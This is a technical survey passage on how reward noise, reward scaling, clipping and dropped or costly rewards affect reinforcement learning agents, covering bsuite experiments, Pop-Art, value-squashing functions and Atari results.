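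*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) measures the error in estimating a fixed policy's value from 25,000 stored steps, with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 on the rewards. The paper's method, which predicts the quantiles of the return, had the smallest errors over ten repetitions, and they changed little as the noise grew. Other distributional methods varied much more from run to run, so predicting a distribution did not by itself make the estimates consistent. Because the policy was fixed, the targets contained no maximum, and the experiment tests only how well these methods handle variance.

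## Noise sweeps in small diagnostic tasks

An agent that plays an Atari game has to interpret images, explore, and connect each point to an action it took many steps earlier. Noise can interfere with any of these, so a lower score does not show which one failed. In Romoff and colleagues' Pong runs, even the reward estimator did not help, probably because the agent won too few points to learn from. Small tasks avoid much of this confusion. The experimenter knows the best possible return and can do a noise sweep, repeating the run at many noise levels, because each run takes little compute.

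*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks. Each experiment fixes the environments, the number of episodes and the analysis, which turns the agent's behaviour into a score from 0 to 1. According to the code repository, *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)*, the environments log the results themselves, so the suite works with any agent. No environment takes more than 30 minutes to run, and testing DQN on the whole suite cost less than $6 in cloud computing in August 2019.

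### Five tasks with and without noise

The noise experiments build on five simple tasks.

| Task | What the agent does | What the task tests beyond basic learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | picks one of 11 arms, which pay 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 | nothing further |
| MNIST | names the digit in a handwritten image, for +1 if right and -1 if wrong | generalisation |
| Catch | moves along the bottom of a 10-by-5 grid to catch a falling block | credit assignment |
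| Cartpole | balances a pole on a moving cart | credit assignment, generalisation |
| Mountain car | drives an underpowered car up a hill | credit assignment, generalisation |

Credit assignment means working out which earlier action led to a reward. In the bandit and MNIST tasks, an episode is a single choice, so the agent doesn't have to work this out.

The noise-free version of each task runs for 10,000 episodes with each of 20 seeds. The score depends on regret, the return the agent missed compared with the best policy. Random play scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. In the bandit, random play earns 0.5 per pull on average, which gives a regret of 5,000 over a run. An agent with a regret of 500 scores 0.9.

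The noise experiments repeat all five tasks with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 added to the rewards. Each noise level is run with four seeds, for 20 runs per task and 100 in total. The scale experiments have the same structure but multiply the rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 instead of adding noise. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports 468 configurations in the whole suite, so the noise and scale experiments make up over 40% of it.

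These details may differ between versions. *Langevin DQN* (Dwaracherla and Van Roy, 2020) gives the range of multipliers as 0.001 to 1,000, and according to a note in the repository, one update changes agents' scores. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same version.

The same σ is also much harder to handle in some tasks than in others. In the bandit, the rewards of the two best arms differ by 0.1, so noise of σ = 1 is ten times the difference the agent has to detect. In MNIST, the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 2, so the same noise is half the difference.

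### Why scale and noise need separate tests

Multiplying every reward by 100 does not change which policy is best or how many samples an agent needs to find it. If the agent does worse after this change, the cause must be one of its settings, such as a learning rate that suits only small rewards. Noise, however, reduces what the agent can learn from each reward, whatever its settings.

Strong noise also makes the observed rewards larger in magnitude, so an agent could fail at σ = 10 just because the rewards are so large. The scale experiments help check this. If an agent performs well with rewards multiplied by 10 but fails with noise of σ = 10, the size of the rewards is probably not the main problem.

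Rescaling rewards helps with their scale but not with noise. In tests on a reduced version of bsuite, reported in a post on ICLR Blogposts, normalising the rewards improved DQN's scale score without a drastic loss elsewhere. But normalisation divides the signal and the noise by the same number. In the bandit with σ = 10, it would divide the rewards by about 10, shrinking σ to about 1 and the difference between the two best arms from 0.1 to about 0.01.

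### How many pulls a bandit needs

Suppose an agent pulls the two best arms n times each and picks the one with the higher average. The difference between the averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). For the agent to pick the better arm 95% of the time, the true difference of 0.1 must be 1.645 times this standard deviation, which gives

n = 2 × (1.645σ/0.1)² ≈ 541σ².

| σ | Pulls per arm | Pulls for both arms |
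|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 49 | 98 |
| 1 | about 540 | about 1,080 |
| 3 | about 4,870 | about 9,740 |
| 10 | about 54,100 | about 108,200 |

Comparing the two arms takes 10,000 times as many pulls when σ is 100 times larger. At σ = 3, the comparison would use almost all of a run's 10,000 pulls. At σ = 10, an agent that spent the whole run on these two arms would still pick the wrong one 31% of the time.

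The agent can score fairly well without finding the best arm, because always pulling the second best gives a score of 0.8. At σ = 10, however, telling even the best arm from the worst, whose average rewards differ by 1, takes about 540 pulls of each. The agent has 11 arms to compare, and pulling bad arms lowers its score. If it tried every arm 300 times and then stayed with the one with the highest average, it would score roughly a third. At σ = 0.1, trying each arm ten times would be enough to score about 0.99. A low score at σ = 10 may therefore reflect the limits of the data rather than a weakness of the agent.

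### How the baseline agents did

Osband and colleagues tested DQN, bootstrapped DQN and a recurrent actor-critic, and published the scores as charts with a short commentary. DQN did quite well on the noise and reward-scale tasks but extremely poorly on exploration and memory. Bootstrapped DQN trains an ensemble of networks and uses their disagreement to guide exploration. It scored much higher than DQN on exploration but about the same on most other tasks, including those with noise.

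The recurrent actor-critic resembles A2C, but its network has a memory. It typically did worse than the other two agents on everything except the memory tasks. It was also behind on the basic tasks without noise, so its weaker results do not show that noise harms actor-critic agents more.

The scale results also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the network's weights. Osband and colleagues trained DQN with three optimisers, after tuning the learning rate of each on the basic tasks. Plain gradient descent did worse than Adam and RMSProp in every category and did particularly badly on scale and generalisation. Adam and RMSProp divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a sudden hundredfold increase in the errors does not make the updates a hundred times larger.

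### Agents with a fixed reward scale

Langevin DQN differs from DQN mainly in adding random noise to the network's weights at each update. This noise makes the agent try actions whose value estimates are still uncertain. Its variance is 2ασ_w²/|D|, so it shrinks as the agent collects more data. Here α is the learning rate, |D| is the number of stored steps, and σ_w² is the assumed variance of the noise in the agent's targets.

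Dwaracherla and Van Roy set σ_w² to 0.005 for the whole suite. With this setting, Langevin DQN did at least as well as DQN in every category except scale. They attribute the weak scale score to using the same σ_w² for every reward scale.

In the bandit task, an ideal version of the agent would be uncertain about an arm's value by about σ_w/√n after n pulls. With ordinary rewards, one pull brings this uncertainty below the difference of 0.1 between neighbouring arms. If the rewards are multiplied by 0.01, the difference is only 0.001, and the agent needs 5,000 pulls of each arm. If they are multiplied by 100, the assumed noise is tiny compared with the rewards, and the agent may settle on the first arm that gives any reward.

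An incorrect σ_w² hurt performance less in the noise experiments. At σ = 10 the reward noise has a variance of 100, which is 20,000 times the assumed value, yet Langevin DQN still kept up with DQN across the noise category. DQN does not account for reward noise either, so this result does not show that the setting is harmless. A seven-network ensemble version had the same weakness, matching or beating a ten-network bootstrapped DQN in every category except scale.

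*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) reports a similar problem in soft Q-learning and K-learning. Both methods choose actions randomly, giving higher probability to those with higher estimated values. In soft Q-learning, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ determines how strongly the agent favours the best action. Both agents used τ = 0.01 throughout, and both did worse than bootstrapped DQN on the scale tasks.

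With ordinary rewards, a soft Q-learning agent that already knows the exact value of every arm would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to pull the best arm as the next best. With rewards multiplied by 0.01, it would be only 1.1 times as likely, and it would score about 0.2.

Dreamer, a later agent, addresses the scale problem directly by normalising returns and predicting rewards and values on a grid whose steps widen as the numbers grow. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, it achieved the best overall result on bsuite, ahead of bootstrapped DQN, and its lead was greatest in the scale category. Dreamer also learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined episodes with predicted rewards. This is much like training with a reward estimator and should help against noise too.

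### What one score leaves out

A noise score averages an agent's results over five noise levels. One agent might score 1 at the three lowest levels, 0.7 at σ = 3 and 0.3 at σ = 10, while another scores 0.8 at every level. Both average 0.8, but the first agent tolerates moderate noise perfectly, and the second has a weakness unrelated to noise. Plotting each agent's score against σ shows the difference.

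The score also counts regret from the first episode onward, so it mixes the speed of learning with the quality of the final policy. An agent that plays at random for 5,000 episodes and perfectly afterwards scores only 0.5. In an extreme case described in the post on ICLR Blogposts, the DQN in Stable-Baselines3, a popular library, takes 10,000 steps by default before it starts to learn. A bandit run lasts only 10,000 steps, so this agent would never start learning and would score about 0 at every noise level.

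The summary score for noise may also partly measure exploration. Osband and colleagues give three other experiments the same label, stochasticity. One of them is a version of Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent finds a treasure only if it moves right at every step. If the summary averages all eight experiments, an agent that never finds the treasure loses an eighth of the possible score, even if it handles noisy rewards well.

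Four seeds per noise level is also a small sample. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the chance of an incorrect claim at 7% in Cartpole and 22% in Mountain Car with three runs, and at 0% and 9% with ten. A dip at a single noise level in bsuite could therefore easily be random variation.

### From small tasks to long ones

bsuite is meant as a quick check before compute-heavy experiments, and its central premise, according to the post on ICLR Blogposts, is that agents with high scores will also do better on harder tasks. Dreamer fits this premise. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. But a strong agent can do well on both diagnostic and harder tasks for many reasons,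 and these results do not include Atari games with added reward noise.

A poor bsuite score can also be misleading. *Acme* (2020), a paper on a software framework for building agents, tested IMPALA, an actor-critic agent designed to train on many machines. Without extra tuning, IMPALA did poorly on bandit-like tasks because their short episodes made its training unstable. That problem would not arise in a game that lasts thousands of steps.

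Task length itself affects how reward noise influences learning. In the bandit and MNIST tasks, the target is the observed reward, so errors can't spread through bootstrapped targets as they do in long episodes. An agent could average noisy rewards well enough to succeed in both tasks and still overestimate values badly in Atari. Catch, Cartpole and Mountain Car involve later rewards, so their separate scores are a better guide to performance on long tasks than the overall average.

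The noisy version of Deep Sea comes closer to a long game. Its largest grids take 50 steps to cross, the agent's moves sometimes have random results, and the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1, equal to the reward for the treasure. But an agent that moves at random has only a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of choosing to move right at every step, so an agent can fail before reward noise makes any difference.

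## Reward clipping in Atari

In bsuite the experimenter chooses the scale of the rewards, but every Atari game has its own. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. To train DQN on different games with the same settings, Mnih and colleagues (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with -1, and left zeros unchanged. Their 2015 version clipped rewards to the range from -1 to 1. Atari scores are whole numbers, so the two rules give the same result as long as nobody adds noise.

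Reward clipping mattered most for setting the learning rate. A network's weights change in proportion to the learning rate and the gradient, and the gradient grows with the size of the values the network has to learn. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* points out that when these values double, the updates to the lower layers quadruple, because the errors and the weights of the last layer both double.

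The same paper measured the gradients of Double DQN on 57 games. Without clipping, the typical gradient differed between games by a factor of more than a million, even leaving out the most extreme 5% of games, so any single learning rate was far too large for some games or far too small for others. Clipping reduced the factor to just under 10,000. Differences remained because games also differ in how often they give points.

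### Pellets and ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, and *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the value of a pellet as 10. Suppose the agent can either eat a pellet at each of the next 20 steps or chase a ghost and catch it at the 20th step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted returns are as follows.

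| Reward used | 20 pellets | One ghost |
|---|---|---|
| True | 182 | 1,322 |
| Clipped | 18.2 | 0.83 |

The ghost is worth 7 times as much as the pellets under the true reward, but clipping makes the pellets worth 22 times as much as the ghost. Clipping also reverses the order if a pellet is worth 25 points, the figure given in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*.

Unlike zero-mean noise, this error does not average out with more data, because the agent receives a reward of exactly 1 for every ghost it eats. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes clipped rewards as partially observable, since rewards of 1 and 1,000 look the same to the agent even when they come from very different situations.

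### Where clipping does little harm

Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where every reward is already -1, 0 or 1. If every reward in a game has the same positive value, clipping only divides the rewards by a constant. If the values differ but are all positive, the agent maximises the number of rewards instead of their sum. This works well when the policy that scores most often also gets the highest total score.

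*Return-based Scaling* (2021) argues that many Atari games are like this. In its experiments, clipping led to a significantly higher mean score than the other methods of handling reward scale. A few games with huge scores can dominate the mean, so the result does not show that clipping was better in most games.

Clipping misleads the agent when the most valuable rewards are rare or take time to reach. It also hides the size of losses. An action that gains 1 point nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 100 has a true average of -9.1 but a clipped average of +0.8. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) notes that in a simplified version of Bowling with one throw per episode, knocking down a single pin would be as good as knocking down all ten with clipped rewards.

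### Pop-Art

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* replaced clipping with Pop-Art, a method that adjusts to the scale of each game's rewards during training. The network outputs a normalised value n, and the agent's value estimate is sn + m, where m and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the learning targets.

1. The agent computes a new target y from the unclipped reward and uses it to update m and s.
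2. It rescales the network's last layer so that all its value estimates stay the same as before.
3. It trains the network to output (y − m)/s.

The second step preserves what the network has already learned when the scale changes. Suppose m = 0, s = 1 and the estimate for some state is 2. If a few large rewards then raise m to 5 and s to 10, an unchanged output of 2 would represent a value of 10 × 2 + 5 = 25. The rescaled layer outputs -0.3 instead, so the estimate remains 10 × (-0.3) + 5 = 2.

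The agent updates m and s before it trains on a target, which limits the effect of a very large reward. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running averages, all normalised targets lie between -100 and 100. With Pop-Art, the size of the typical gradient varied by a factor of less than 100 across games.

The unclipped agent, which used Pop-Art, scored higher than clipped Double DQN in 31 of 57 games and lower in 25, and both scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median difference was 0.4 percentage points and the mean difference was 34, both in favour of Pop-Art. The differences in individual games were much larger.

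| Game | Random policy | Double DQN, clipped | Double DQN with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 14,840 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Bowling | 23 | 68 | 102 |
| Tennis | -23.8 | -22.8 | 12.1 |
| Pong | -20.7 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 60,142 | 589 |

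In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything else that moved, but this safer strategy earned more points in the long run. Both agents used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away, so the Pop-Art agent pursued the unclipped score over too short a period.

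Some of the differences don't come from what the agents could observe. An agent that learns successfully from the true reward should at least beat random play, so the Star Gunner result looks as if training failed. In Tennis every point counts as 1, so clipping doesn't change the rewards, yet the score rose by 35 points without clipping. Normalised targets may have helped there, or the difference may be due to chance. The Double DQN scores in the table also come from an earlier paper. The comparison is good evidence that an agent can do without clipping, but it doesn't measure how much clipping itself affects the score in each game.

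### One network for 57 games

Scale matters even more when one network learns many games at once, because the games with the largest returns dominate its updates. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) describes training the distributed actor-critic agent IMPALA on all 57 games together. The version of Pop-Art used there keeps a separate mean and standard deviation for each game. The running mean exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 in Bowling. The table gives the median score, with human play as 100%.

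| Agent | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without clipping, plain IMPALA learned nothing in at least half of the games. With Pop-Art, clipping made little difference. Pop-Art also improved the score when rewards were clipped, since returns still vary with how often a game gives points and how well the agent plays. A version of IMPALA with Pop-Art's separate value output for each game, but without its normalisation, did slightly worse than the original, so the extra outputs did not explain the gain.

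Pop-Art may adapt better to large rewards than to small ones. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied the rewards in Catch by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 and trained A2C with 12 seeds per setting. On a scale where random play scores about 0, plain A2C scored 0.993 with ordinary rewards and 0.002 with large ones. Adding Pop-Art raised the score with large rewards to 0.996. With small rewards, A2C scored below 0.01 both with and without Pop-Art.

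One possible reason is that the running standard deviation rises quickly but falls slowly. If it starts at 1 and each new target has a weight of 0.0003, as in Hessel and colleagues' agent, a single target of 1,000 raises it to about 17. Falling from 1 to 0.001 would take about 46,000 updates, but the runs in Catch lasted 2,000 iterations.

### Squashing values instead of rewards

Pohlen and colleagues left the rewards unchanged and compressed the values instead. Their agent, a variant of DQN, learns a squashed value h(Q), where

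h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

This function turns 10 into 2.4, 100 into 10 and 1,600 into 55. To compute a target, the agent converts its estimate for the next state back to the original scale, adds the reward, and squashes the result:

y = h(r + γ h⁻¹(max Q(s′, a′))).

The agent squashes the total rather than each reward, which preserves more of the difference between the choices. In the Ms. Pac-Man example, h turns the pellets' return of 182 into 14 and the ghost's return of 1,322 into 49, so the ghost remains the better choice. If the agent squashed each reward before adding them up, the pellets would come to 44 and the ghost to 45, almost a tie.

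Pohlen and colleagues proved that squashing values leaves the best policy unchanged if nothing in the task is random. With randomness the best policy can change, because averaging squashed values and then reversing the squashing doesn't generally give the original average. For example, if noise raises or lowers a reward of 100 by 50 with equal probability, the average is still 100, but the agent learns a value of about 94.5. Zero-mean noise therefore lowers positive values, and if it is stronger after one action than after another, it can reverse the ranking of the two actions. For random tasks, the proof that learning settles on stable values requires a discount factor below about 0.02, but the agent used 0.999.

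The larger of the agent's two versions outscored an average human in 40 of 42 games, though it also learned from human demonstrations. In a test on six games, the agent did significantly worse without the squashing function, and it also did worse overall when Pop-Art replaced the function. Pohlen and colleagues suggest this happened because the demonstrations contained large rewards before Pop-Art's running averages had time to adjust. The comparison with Pop-Art may therefore not hold for agents that learn without demonstrations.

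Dreamer, the agent that Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, also trains on unclipped rewards. It uses a stronger squashing function,

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1),

which turns 10 into 2.4 and 1,600 into 7.4. The agent predicts a probability for each point on a grid of possible returns, and the points are evenly spaced on the symlog scale. A return that falls between two points counts partly towards each, in proportions that preserve its value. To get its estimate, Dreamer averages the grid points on the original scale. Returns of 50 and 150 then still average 100, so this method avoids the bias that noise causes in Pohlen and colleagues' targets.

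### Clipping in later agents

*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes squashed targets as the dominant method for learning from unclipped Atari rewards. The agent in *Agent57* (2020), the first to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games, used them.

Many researchers still clip rewards. *ANO* (2026) and *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) both trained Atari agents on the signs of the rewards and reported raw scores. Stable-Baselines3's standard preprocessing for Atari games, *Atari Wrappers*, also clips rewards to -1, 0 or 1 by default. An experimenter who uses such a wrapper may therefore clip rewards without having decided to, which matters when the experiment also adds noise.

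### Noise before or after clipping

If the experimenter clips rewards before adding Gaussian noise, a true reward of 1 still averages 1, and the error at each step is unbounded, with standard deviation σ. Clipping after the noise is added limits the error but also shrinks the signal. With σ = 1, clipping cuts observed rewards above 1 to 1 but leaves most of those below 1 unchanged, so a true reward of 1 averages 0.61. A true reward of 0 still averages 0 because clipping affects positive and negative noise equally.

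The two clipping rules give the same results for whole-number rewards but sharply different ones once the rewards contain noise. The table shows what each rule does to a true reward of 1 and to an empty step (a true reward of 0).

| σ of noise added before clipping | Cut to [-1, 1]: average for a true 1 | Cut to [-1, 1]: standard deviation on an empty step | Sign only: average for a true 1 | Sign only: standard deviation on an empty step |
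|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 1 |

Applying the sign rule after adding noise to the raw score turns every reward of 0 into +1 or -1, however small the noise. On steps with no reward, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 therefore becomes noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Clipping rewards to the range from -1 to 1 is gentler, but it doesn't make very noisy rewards easier to learn from. At σ = 10, it reduces the noise on a step with no reward to a tenth and the signal to less than a tenth. The agent therefore needs about 1.5 times as many samples to tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 0 as it would if the noise were added after clipping. Clipping after the noise helps more against rare, extreme errors, such as a faulty sensor that occasionally reports a reward of 1,000.

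Adding noise before clipping can restore a little of the information that clipping removes. With σ = 1 and the range rule, a true reward of 1 averages 0.61 after clipping, a reward of 2 averages 0.92, and a reward of 10 averages 1. With enough data, an agent could then learn that a reward of 2 is better than a reward of 1, which it could never learn from clipped rewards without noise.

Wang and colleagues clipped Atari rewards before adding noise, since their confusion matrices flip rewards among the clipped values. Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2022) also clipped rewards first in *Improving the Diversity of Bootstrapped DQN by Replacing Priors with Noise*, but they added Gaussian noise to the learning target rather than the reward.

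Romoff and colleagues define the observed reward as r plus noise, and their scores suggest that r was the clipped reward. The smallest reward in Seaquest is 20 points, so noise of σ = 0.4 would be at most 2% of a raw reward, yet A2C lost more than nine tenths of its lead over random play at that noise level. Clipping by sign after adding the noise would not fit the results either, because σ = 0.1 would then have done about as much damage as σ = 0.4, whereas A2C's score in Breakout fell step by step as σ rose. Limiting rewards to the range from -1 to 1 after adding noise would give almost the same results at these noise levels, as the first two rows of the table show.

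Clipping rewards before adding noise also puts the noise on the same scale in every game. With σ = 0.4, the noise's standard deviation is 40% of the size of any single clipped reward in Pong, Seaquest or Beam Rider. For an agent that learns from raw scores, such as one with Pop-Art, the same noise would be negligible in Seaquest and serious in Pong. Games still differ in how often they give rewards, so using the same σ does not make them equally hard.

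### What success with clipped rewards means

Agents can reach good scores with no information about the size of rewards. In *ANO*, PPO trained only on the signs of rewards and reached about 89% of the human score in raw points, averaged over the middle half of the results. Such agents may still be sensitive to noise. Noise of σ = 0.4 reduced the A2C agent's average score in Breakout from 252 to 6.9, and that agent had most likely learned from clipped rewards too.

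Clipping can perturb rewards much more than Gaussian noise does, as measured by mean squared error. If a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man counts as 1, a ghost worth 1,600 points should count as 160, but clipping reduces it to 1, an error of 159. With one such ghost in every 1,000 steps, the mean squared error is about 25, compared with 0.16 for Gaussian noise of σ = 0.4. Mean squared error worked fairly well for comparing Gaussian noise with random replacement, but it fails for clipping.

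Clipping changes the reward only on steps where the agent gains or loses points, and it keeps the sign. All other steps still give a reward of exactly 0, so the agent can tell from a single positive reward that it gained points, and when. Gaussian noise also adds false rewards to steps where the score doesn't change.

A direct test would multiply each nonzero reward by a random positive number. This would make the size of rewards unreliable but preserve their sign and timing. If the agents rely on sign and timing rather than size, their scores should fall far less than under Gaussian noise with the same mean squared error.

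## Rewards that are observed only sometimes or at a cost

When rewards are dropped, the agent observes 0 instead of the true reward with probability p, so it can miss a reward entirely, whereas clipping hides only the reward's size. If p is the same at every step, dropping multiplies every policy's expected return by 1 − p and so preserves the ranking of policies. Unlike a flip, dropping adds no constant, so the ranking also holds in tasks such as Hopper, where the length of an episode depends on the policy.

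Randomly dropping rewards makes the observed rewards noisier. If a reward r is replaced by zero with probability p, the observed reward has a mean of (1 − p)r and a standard deviation of r√(p(1 − p)). The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √(p/(1 − p)), which equals 1 at p = 0.5, 3 at p = 0.9 and about 4.4 at p = 0.95.

### How many rewards an agent needs

Romoff and colleagues trained PPO on the four MuJoCo tasks while dropping between 60% and 95% of the rewards.

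| Task | Clean | 60% dropped | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,392 | 1,613 | 1,232 | 1,293 | 1,239 | 98 |
| Hopper | 1,855 | 1,675 | 1,884 | 1,721 | 1,024 | 1,032 |
| Walker2d | 2,341 | 1,692 | 1,358 | 1,655 | 680 | 601 |
| Reacher | -6.5 | -8.4 | -8.5 | -10.8 | -15.6 | -53.3 |

In HalfCheetah, PPO does almost as well with one reward in ten as with all of them, but its return collapses with one in twenty. The relative noise rises by less than half between one in ten and one in twenty, so this increase does not explain why the drop is so sudden.

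A2C lost more in the Atari games, even though fewer rewards were missing.

| Game | Clean | 30% dropped | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 252 | 256 | 223 | 102 |
| Space Invaders | 630 | 563 | 496 | 348 |
| Seaquest | 1,381 | 1,196 | 938 | 400 |
| Beam Rider | 2,152 | 1,555 | 919 | 492 |
| Qbert | 4,540 | 2,535 | 1,666 | 564 |
| Pong | 9.95 | -0.5 | -6.7 | -20.3 |

The next table gives the smallest tested share of rewards with which the agent kept 50% or 80% of its clean lead over a random policy.

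| Task | Rewards needed for half the lead | Rewards needed for 80% of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 10% |
| Hopper | 5% | 20% |
| Reacher | 10% | 20% |
| Walker2d | 20% | more than 40% |
| Breakout | 50% | 50% |
| Space Invaders, Seaquest | 50% | 70% |
| Beam Rider, Qbert, Pong | 70% | more than 70% |

The gap probably arises mainly because MuJoCo tasks give a reward at every step. An agent that sees only one reward in ten still gets about 100 per episode in HalfCheetah, and neighbouring steps earn similar amounts. In Pong, an untrained agent wins very few points, and dropping three quarters of them leaves it with almost no examples of success. The Atari scores are also averaged over all of training, so slow learning lowers them. The agents also differ in how they handle smaller rewards. PPO implementations commonly rescale the policy's learning signal in each batch, which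 offsets the reduction in rewards. A2C implementations usually don't, so A2C's bonus for random actions gains weight as the rewards shrink.

The reward estimator helped mainly when few rewards were left. With 95% of rewards dropped, it raised PPO's return from 98 to 593 in HalfCheetah and from 1,032 to 1,863 in Hopper, so plain PPO had not used all the information in the remaining rewards. But with 90% dropped in Reacher, it lowered the return from -15.6 to -25.2. Romoff and colleagues suggest that the estimator learns poorly because nearly all of its training examples are zeros.

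### Why a little added noise does as much harm

In Pong, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 points reduced A2C's score to 0.07, about as much as dropping 30% of all points did. Gaussian noise changes the reward on every step, whereas dropping can affect only the small fraction of steps where a point is scored.

The two perturbations can be compared by the ratio of the standard deviation they introduce to the expected value of a point. With γ = 0.99, Gaussian noise gives the discounted return a standard deviation of 7.1σ, and a point is worth 1, so the ratio is 7.1σ. For a point that is dropped with probability p, the ratio is √(p/(1 − p)). The table lists the settings in order of this ratio.

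| Perturbation | Noise relative to one point | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% dropped | 0.65 | -0.5 | 256 | 563 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 223 | 543 |
| 50% dropped | 1.0 | -6.7 | 223 | 496 |
| σ = 0.2 | 1.4 | -14.6 | 114 | 421 |
| 75% dropped | 1.7 | -20.3 | 102 | 348 |
| σ = 0.3 | 2.1 | -20.5 | 28 | 301 |

The scores are in almost exactly this order. The other three games follow it less closely, and the calculation ignores noise from all other points in the same stretch of play, so it is only a rough guide.

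This result does not carry over to HalfCheetah, where PPO scored 1,239 with 90% of rewards dropped but only 977 with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. One likely reason is that the error from dropping a reward cannot exceed the reward, so it is small when rewards are small, while Gaussian noise does not shrink with the reward. The mean squared error was 0.002 to 0.004 for dropped rewards and 0.010 for Gaussian noise. But the error from dropping was about the same with 80% and 95% of rewards dropped, even though the return collapsed at 95%, so this error is a poor guide to how much dropping an agent can tolerate.

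### A missing reward is not a zero

In these experiments, the agent cannot tell a dropped reward from a true reward of 0. Suppose an action always earns 1 and half of its rewards are dropped. Recording the missing rewards as 0 creates all of the noise in this example, because it turns a constant reward into a random mixture of 0s and 1s that averages 0.5. An agent that knew which rewards were missing would learn the exact value from the first reward it saw.

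Recording unseen rewards as zeros can also reverse their ranking if some rewards are observed more often than others. If a camera catches 30% of the rewards in one room and all of them in another, a reward of 1 in the first room averages 0.3 and looks worse than a reward of 0.5 in the second.

An agent that knows a reward is missing can skip the update, predict the reward from those it has seen, or act to make the reward visible. Skipping wastes information, because a step without a reward still shows where an action leads. *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process* (2025) tested this in simulations with a fixed set of recorded episodes, only some of which included rewards. Its method estimated rewards from the episodes that included them and transitions from all the episodes, and it found better policies than Q-learning using only the episodes with rewards. The methods also differed in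 other ways, so the extra transitions may not account for all of the gain.

Experiments may also withhold rewards until the end of an episode. *APPLE* (2025) trained deep agents on CircleSquare, a small task in which the agent gathers information and makes predictions, and rewarded only the last prediction. Both versions of its agent still learned the task, one slightly more slowly. The last reward was always visible, so the agents faced a credit assignment problem rather than the randomness of dropped rewards.

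### Paying to see a reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that observe a reward only if they pay a query cost c. The reward counts towards the agent's score whether or not the agent sees it. In a bandit task with n pulls, the agent tries to minimise its expected regret,

E[Σ(μ* − R_t + cQ_t)],

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm, R_t is the reward at pull t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent pays to see it and 0 otherwise.

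A query is worth making only if the answer might change what the agent does. Suppose arm A is known to give a reward of 0.5 per pull. Arm B also gives a fixed reward, which the agent believes is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.2. B's expected reward is 0.45, so without a query the agent should always pull A.

Now suppose the agent pulls B once and pays to see the reward. If B pays 0.7, the agent stays with it and earns 0.7n. If B pays 0.2, the agent earns 0.2 once and then 0.5 on each of the other n − 1 pulls. The average of the two cases is 0.6n − 0.15, compared with 0.5n for always pulling A, so the query is worthwhile if

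c < 0.1n − 0.15.

With 10 pulls left, the agent should give up at most 0.85 in reward for the query, and with 100 left, at most 9.85. If the query takes away 1 unit of reward, it is worthwhile only if at least 12 pulls remain. Information is worth less as fewer pulls remain, so the best strategy is to make all queries first and then stop querying.

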